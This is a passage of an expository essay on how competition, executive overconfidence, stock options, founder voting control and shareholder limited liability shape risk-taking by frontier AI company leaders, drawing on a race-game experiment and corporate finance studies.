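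The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and its players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. That difference is less certain than it looks because this group played months after most of the others, and about 70 per cent of its players were South African, compared with about a quarter of the 60 per cent group.

The rules help to explain why the higher risk had so little effect. Take a game of nine rounds, the expected length, with a maximum risk of 90 per cent. Two players who always choose Safe earn 9 units each from the rounds and share the prize, for a total of 59. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins by half a step and runs a risk of only 10 per cent:

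0.9 × (8 × 1 + 2.4 + 100) ≈ 99 units on average.

The other player gets 8.6. Choosing Unsafe in every round against a Safe player would be a poor choice because it would earn only about 12 units on average. But playing Unsafe in a few rounds was very profitable at either level of risk.

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns and found a clear one. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it. The researchers connect this with a fear of falling behind, but it could also be ordinary calculation, since a player who stayed half a step behind lost the whole prize.

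The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result only just reached statistical significance in one analysis and missed it in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates are reversed, with those further ahead more likely to choose it again. The researchers found these patterns by exploring the data, so a new experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

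The participants also risked only their own earnings, so the experiment leaves out the hazard externality, the harm to others that makes a race between AI companies everyone's concern. People might be more careful if their choices endangered others, or less careful because they would bear only part of the loss. The players had no company or reputation at stake and no long history of quarrels with their opponent.

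The experiment suggests that people who do not especially like risk will take it when their opponent does. If this is also true of chief executives, replacing a bold leader with a cautious one might change less than expected while the company's rivals stayed the same. Language models are no substitute for people in such experiments, since *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) found that different models playing the same game chose Unsafe anywhere from 17 to 83 per cent of the time in the first five rounds.

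### Why the leaders don't simply agree

The companies have only a few leaders, who have already signed one accord together, so it may seem that they could end the race by agreeing to slow down. Gan's figures suggest that they would all be richer if they did.

One reply is that these leaders' power depends on staying ahead. Investors, researchers and governments listen to Amodei and Altman largely because their companies have some of the best models. A leader who gave up that position would lose much of his influence over the other companies, and his board might replace him before he could do so. This is a strong argument against slowing down alone, but a weaker one against an agreement to slow down together, because a rule that slowed every company equally would leave them in the same order.

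The reply is stronger for companies outside the agreement. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google slowed down and DeepSeek did not, they would eventually lose the lead that made their agreement worth having. They could still delay for about as long as their lead lasted, provided they could tell how close the nearest outsider was. With a six-month lead, for example, they could wait nearly six months without falling behind. The leaders could therefore slow AI for a while, but probably could not hold it back for years without help from governments.

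They would also disagree about the terms. A rule that kept the companies in their current order would suit the one in front. Musk, whose company was behind in 2026, would do better under the pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe, in which the leader waits while the follower catches up. Even two leaders who feared AI equally could each reject the terms the other preferred.

Tan proposes sharing the prize, so that coming second is less bad. In the earlier example, where a catastrophe means a loss of 100, the loser would need a guarantee of almost half the value of AGI before the two states would wait as long as they should. Alphabet's stake in Anthropic already works in a similar way on a small scale. But companies can share money much more easily than control or scientific credit. If Hassabis mainly wants to be the person who solves intelligence, he will mind losing almost as much with that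 stake as without it.

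## What studies of executives in other industries found

If competition sets the pace of AI development, it should matter little who runs OpenAI or Anthropic. Nobody can observe how a frontier company would have developed under a different chief executive. But thousands of ordinary companies have changed leaders, and economists have used those changes to estimate how much the person in charge affects a company.

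### Whether the person at the top matters

If a company starts buying other businesses soon after a manager arrives, and the manager's next employer then does the same, the manager is the most likely common cause. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, looked for such patterns among about 500 senior managers who each spent at least three years at two or more large American companies between 1969 and 1999. They allowed for each company's usual behaviour, its finances and the year, then calculated how much of the remaining variation was associated with the manager.

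In Bertrand and Schoar's sample, the average company made about 0.7 acquisitions a year. A manager at the 75th percentile (keener on acquisitions than three-quarters of the others) added 0.44 to that figure, and one at the 25th percentile subtracted 0.49. Managers' identities also explained an extra 5 percentage points of the variation in research spending. Companies mostly changed course after the manager arrived, not in the three years before, so the managers probably helped cause the change. But a board that wants the company to expand will look for a manager who likes expanding, so Bertrand and Schoar did not claim to have measured the effect of managers alone.

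Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, studied companies whose chief executives left for reasons unconnected with the company's plans, such as a sudden death. If leaders impose personal styles, these companies should have changed unusually often afterwards, but they did not. Large changes did follow other departures, especially where the board had many candidates to choose from. This suggests that a leader's style matters, but that boards largely choose it. Most frontier AI companies, however, are led by their founders, so no board chose the leader for his style.

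*Revisiting managerial “style”* (Jarosiewicz and Ross, 2023) made a more damaging criticism. Jarosiewicz and Ross repeated Bertrand and Schoar's analysis and got mostly weaker results. When they randomly assigned the managers to companies where they had never worked, these invented careers explained company policy about as well as the real ones. Carow (2024), in *A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model*, defends the method in part. He simulated companies in which managers did matter and found that random reassignment can miss the effect when few managers change employer, so he recommends testing each set of data separately. The size of the original effect remains in doubt, but the criticism doesn't show that it is zero.

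Chance also complicates estimates of how much leaders affect profits. If a company has three chief executives in twenty years and its profits vary at random, one of the three will still have the best average, which can be mistaken for skill. *How much do CEOs really matter?* (Fitza, 2017) defends Fitza's earlier finding that most of the apparent effect arises in this way. He had replaced real profits with random numbers and found that chief executives still seemed to explain 13.3 per cent of the variation. After allowing for this error, he could clearly distinguish only 3.9 to 5.0 per cent from chance.

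Quigley and Graffin disagree in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (2017). They studied 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 American companies from 1993 to 2012. The usual measure of a model's fit rises whenever an analyst adds variables, even useless ones, and giving each chief executive a separate variable adds thousands. Correcting for this removed the CEO effect from the random data but left most of it in the real data.

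| Method | Variation in real profits that chief executives seem to explain | The same for random numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitza's calculation | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin, same method | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, corrected for the number of variables | 13.0% | 0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, with a model that groups leaders by company and industry | 21.8% | 0.1% |

Fitza answered that even the more advanced model fails under realistic assumptions about chance. He has a point, because luck in business often lasts for years, as when a product stays in fashion, but the random numbers used to represent it changed every year. The true figure probably lies between his 4 per cent and their 22 per cent.

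Chief executives may have a larger effect at AI companies than at average ones. In *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon compared Danish companies when their chief executives were in hospital and when they were at work. Profitability fell during the absences, most of all in growing companies, family-controlled ones and industries that depend on skilled people. Illness among other senior managers did not have a similar effect. But most of the companies were small, and a company can do worse without its leader even if any competent replacement would have run it the same way.

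Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, also tracked managers across companies and measured how strongly each company's shares moved with the whole market. They found that managers affected this too, and that the effects were larger where managers had more influence. Dessein and Santos, in *Managerial Style and Attention*, offer a theory of when such effects grow. Managers of a complex business can't attend to everything and tend to focus on what they already understand, so small differences in expertise can lead to very different companies. If the theory is right, a former safety researcher such as Amodei and a former start-up investor such as Altman could run similar laboratories quite differently. But none of these researchers measured how carefully a company tests a dangerous product, and a leader could influence that more or less than he influences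 profits.

### Leaders who overrate their companies

Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, used public records of stock options to identify overconfident chief executives. These options give an executive the right to buy company shares at a fixed price, typically for ten years. Because a chief executive's salary and reputation already depend on the company, a cautious one would use the options once they became valuable, sell the shares and invest the money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate's best-known measure classifies a chief executive as overconfident if he kept options into their final year even though the share price was by then at least 40 per cent above the fixed price.

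In Malmendier and Tate's sample of 477 large American companies from 1980 to 1994, chief executives who held on to their options didn't beat the stock market on average by waiting, so it's unlikely that they knew something investors did not. Their companies' investment also depended more on available cash than other companies' did. Malmendier and Tate's explanation is that an overconfident leader expects too much from his projects and thinks investors undervalue his company's shares, so he overspends when the company has its own money and holds back when he would have to sell new shares to pay for a project.

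Overconfident leaders also buy more companies. *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2007) found that their odds of making an acquisition were 65 per cent higher than those of other leaders. If a typical chief executive had a 20 per cent chance of buying a company in a given year, an overconfident one would have a chance of about 29 per cent. The published version of the paper reports that investors were sceptical of these deals, with the buyer's shares falling by 0.9 per cent on average when an overconfident leader announced one, compared with about 0.1 per cent for other leaders.

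The evidence that cash flow affects investment more under overconfident leaders is less robust than its fame suggests. Malmendier and Tate updated their own work in a 2015 review, *Behavioral CEOs*, using data on 2,341 companies between 1997 and 2012. A one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow increased investment by 8 per cent of a standard deviation more under overconfident leaders than under others. But the difference was no longer statistically significant when they measured cash flow and investment in the same year.

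The credit crisis that began in August 2007 provided a better test. Some companies happened to have at least 30 per cent of their long-term debt due in 2008, just as borrowing became expensive. Among these companies, overconfident leaders cut investment by over half a standard deviation more than their peers. Nobody had chosen these leaders with the crisis in mind, so the comparison is better evidence that overconfidence caused the difference, but it rests on only about 33 companies.

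Critics have mainly questioned whether keeping stock options too long is a good measure of overconfidence. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) lists other reasons to keep an option, including lower taxes, a liking for risk and company rules against selling. The paper compares the measure with a consulting firm's reports on four-hour interviews with 67 future chief executives. The nine who later kept their options too long had scored lower on listening, openness to criticism and analytical skill. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the measure does capture overconfidence, though nine people is a very small sample.

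Applying the measure directly to AI leaders would be a mistake. Amodei kept nearly all his shares when Anthropic went public. An ordinary executive who did that would look overconfident, but Amodei had promised most of his shares to charity.

In Malmendier and Tate's theory, overconfident leaders of ordinary companies spend less when they depend on outside money, because they think investors offer too little for the company's shares. But Malmendier and Tate point out that investors can sometimes be even more optimistic than an overconfident chief executive, who can then sell shares at a price he likes and no longer has this reason to hold back. Anthropic and OpenAI have raised very large sums from eager investors, so the need for outside money has probably done little to restrain their leaders.

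Overconfidence about safety could matter more than overconfidence about profits. People tend to overrate themselves most when they feel in control, badly want a good result and have no clear standard for comparing themselves with others. All three conditions apply to a leader who believes his company is safer than its rivals. In particular, there is no agreed measure of how safe a future superintelligence would be. Experience in a senior job does not prevent overconfidence. In surveys that Malmendier and Tate cite, American finance chiefs gave ranges that they were 80 per cent sure would contain the stock market's return, but only 36 per cent of the ranges did.

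Giving an overconfident leader shares does not correct this kind of mistake, because he already believes he is doing what is best for shareholders. Malmendier and Tate recommend closer monitoring instead. They also cite studies that found overconfident leaders' companies were more innovative, particularly in competitive industries. A board looking for a breakthrough may therefore want an overconfident leader, even if the same trait makes him a poor judge of the danger.

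### Options and the taste for risk

Options can encourage gambling because the holder shares in the gains but not in the losses. If a $100 share rises to $150, an option to buy it at $100 is worth at least $50. If the share falls to $50, its owner loses $50, but an executive with the option doesn't use it. But options also tie more of an executive's wealth to the share price, which may make a cautious person more careful. Theory alone cannot settle which effect is stronger.

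Companies may also grant more options when they want more risk, so a simple comparison between companies is weak evidence that options cause risk-taking. Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, avoided this problem by using two kinds of change in grant value that did not depend on how much risk a company wanted. Their data covered chief executives of about 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies from 1992 to 2010. Some companies fix the dollar value of the yearly grant for a few years, usually two, and then raise it. Shue and Townsend predicted the date of each rise from the length of the previous cycle, so a sudden change of plan could not affect the predicted date. Other companies fix the number of options instead. When an industry's share prices rise, a grant of 100,000 new options becomes more valuable, while a grant fixed at $1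 million does not.

Both methods gave similar estimates, with a 10 per cent increase in new options raising the volatility of the company's shares by 2.8 to 4.2 per cent. A share whose price normally varies by 40 per cent a year would vary by about 41 or 42 per cent. The result depends on the assumption that the two kinds of company would otherwise have reacted to rising markets in the same way. Shue and Townsend ran several tests of this assumption but could not prove it.

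Most of the extra risk came from borrowing, and options had only a modest, generally insignificant effect on investment. A chief executive can increase a company's debt quickly, but changing its technology takes years. The effect may have been stronger in finance and high technology, but this is still weak evidence that options would lead someone to skip safety tests.

Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn (2013), in *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk-Taking*, studied what happened when companies suddenly became riskier. According to the paper's 2011 version, the risk came from the discovery that a chemical their workers had been exposed to could cause cancer, which threatened the companies with lawsuits and new regulation. Computerwoche's *Daredevil Execs?* puts the number of companies at 69. Boards had set managers' pay before anyone expected the added risk. They then reduced managers' exposure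 to the share price, but managers' existing holdings changed little for several years, so the researchers could see how different incentives affected managers' responses.

Managers whose pay was less like a stock option reduced debt and research spending, held more cash, and bought businesses in unrelated industries. These steps protected the company but would not have made workers safer. An AI company could likewise prepare for lawsuits over its models by holding more cash, without making the models less dangerous.

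Most frontier leaders hold ordinary shares, which can fall as well as rise, so these findings apply less to them than to an executive with a large option grant. Musk's Tesla award is the closest to an option, since he gets a great deal if he meets a target and nothing if he misses it. But these studies measured how salaried executives respond to somewhat larger grants, and a change that would matter a lot to those executives may hardly matter to someone with tens of billions of dollars.

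### Bankers who lost their own money

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), by Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz, compared the shareholdings and pay of chief executives at 95 American banks in 2006 with how the banks performed during the 2008 crisis. Banks whose leaders' interests were closer to shareholders' did no better, and by some measures did worse, which is evidence against the idea that owning a large stake makes leaders careful. More options or larger bonuses did not predict worse results.

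The bankers hadn't seen the crisis coming. They did not sell their shares in advance, and lost an average of about $30 million each. Fahlenbrach and Stulz infer that the bankers mistakenly thought shareholders would welcome the risks they took.

The two economists studied a single crisis and had no accident of timing to help them isolate the cause. Bold executives, for example, may both hold more shares and run riskier banks. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann raised another objection in *The Wages of Failure* (2010). Since 2000, the top five executives at Bear Stearns had taken out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. When the two investment banks collapsed, these executives lost a great deal on paper but remained very rich.

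The Anthropic founders' $280 million sales protect them in a similar way. Their remaining stakes are far larger than the bankers' were, and they have thought much harder about how their product might cause a disaster. But the bankers' losses still show that people with a lot of their own money at risk can misjudge the danger, so even a stake worth billions isn't proof of good judgement.

### Founders and supervoting shares

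Founder-led companies have done well for investors. In *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (2009), Fahlenbrach found that founders ran 11 per cent of the largest listed American companies. These companies spent more on research and equipment than the others. An investor who had put equal amounts into each founder-led company from 1993 to 2002 would have beaten the benchmark by 8.3 per cent a year, or by 4.4 per cent after allowing for other differences between the companies.

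Founders who fail early rarely end up running a large listed company, so comparing those who do with other chief executives may overstate how much founders improve performance. Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira tried to isolate the founders' effect in *Understanding the Relationship between Founder-CEOs and Firm Performance* (2009). They used the number of people who had founded each company and the proportion who had died, since both affect whether a founder is still in charge. They again found that founders improved performance, and by more than a simple comparison suggests. Their method works only if these two facts are not otherwise connected to the company's performance, which is doubtful because companies with dead founders tend to be old.

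Founders also seem to be more overconfident than hired executives. Joon Mahn Lee, Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Hailiang Chen (2017) compared the two groups at large and medium-sized American companies like those Shue and Townsend studied. Founders spoke more optimistically on Twitter and to investors, overestimated future profits more often, and waited longer to exercise their stock options. Overconfidence could explain both their spending on research and some of their mistakes.

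The record is worse when founders or other insiders hold a much larger fraction of the votes than of the shares. Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick (2010) studied American companies with two classes of shares between 1995 and 2002. Companies were worth more when insiders owned more of the shares and less when they held more of the votes. To test whether insiders' shares and votes caused these differences, they used features that predicted which companies would adopt two classes when they went public, such as having a person's name in the company's name. The resulting estimates were similar but less certain.

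Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie (2009) found that as the gap between insiders' voting power and their share ownership grew, chief executives received more pay and made more acquisitions that reduced the company's value. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste (2024) compared companies with one and two classes of shares from the day they went public. Those with two classes were worth more at first, but the advantage faded over the following years. This may be because investors value a founder's vision while it is new, but the founder can keep voting control long after that vision is outdated.

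Anthropic's founders already hold a much larger portion of the votes than of the shares, and the gap will grow as they give shares away. Evidence on supervoting shares suggests that the founders' control will cost investors little at first but more over time.

But these studies count anything that lowers the share price as a failure. If Amodei delayed a profitable model for a year because testers found it dangerous, investors would lose money, and an economist using the same methods would record another founder abusing his votes. The lower value of such companies is therefore not, by itself, evidence against founder control of AI. The behaviour that Masulis and colleagues found is more worrying, because those insiders used their freedom to pay themselves more and build larger companies, neither of which benefited the public.

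### Harm that the share price leaves out

Few researchers have asked whether a leader's stake affects people outside the company. The closest study, *Socioemotional Wealth and Corporate Responses to Institutional Pressures* (2010) by Pascual Berrone and colleagues, examined toxic emissions from 194 American companies between 1998 and 2002. Family-controlled companies polluted less than others, particularly when they operated in one area. Among the other companies, those whose chief executives owned more shares had worse environmental records.

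These are correlations, but they fit a simple explanation. A family that lives near its factory has to face the neighbours, while a hired executive with many shares gains from cutting costs. Frontier AI leaders may care about their reputations as much as any family does, but most of the people their models could harm live far away and will never meet them.

Harming outsiders can even be the best choice for shareholders. Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales (2017) used documents from lawsuits to study the chemical company DuPont, which for decades had released a toxic substance used to make Teflon. The pollution eventually cost DuPont about $1 billion. Shapira and Zingales concluded that its managers knew the risks, but that polluting was still the profitable choice at the time because the company might well have escaped punishment. This is only one case, but aligning managers' pay or loyalties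 more closely with shareholders' interests would not have prevented the pollution.

Shareholders also cannot lose more than their shares are worth, however much damage the company does. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can release a model that has a 95 per cent chance of adding $100 billion to its value. The other 5 per cent is the chance that the model does $5 trillion of damage and bankrupts the company. For shareholders, the release is worth on average:

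0.95 × $100 billion − 0.05 × $1 trillion = $45 billion.

If they had to bear all the damage, it would be worth:

0.95 × $100 billion − 0.05 × $5 trillion = −$155 billion.

With these invented numbers, a founder with 1.4 per cent of the company would gain $630 million on average from the release, and one with twice as many shares would gain $1.26 billion. More shares would therefore give a leader a stronger financial reason to go ahead despite the risk of any disaster he could expect to survive. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be different, because he would die too.
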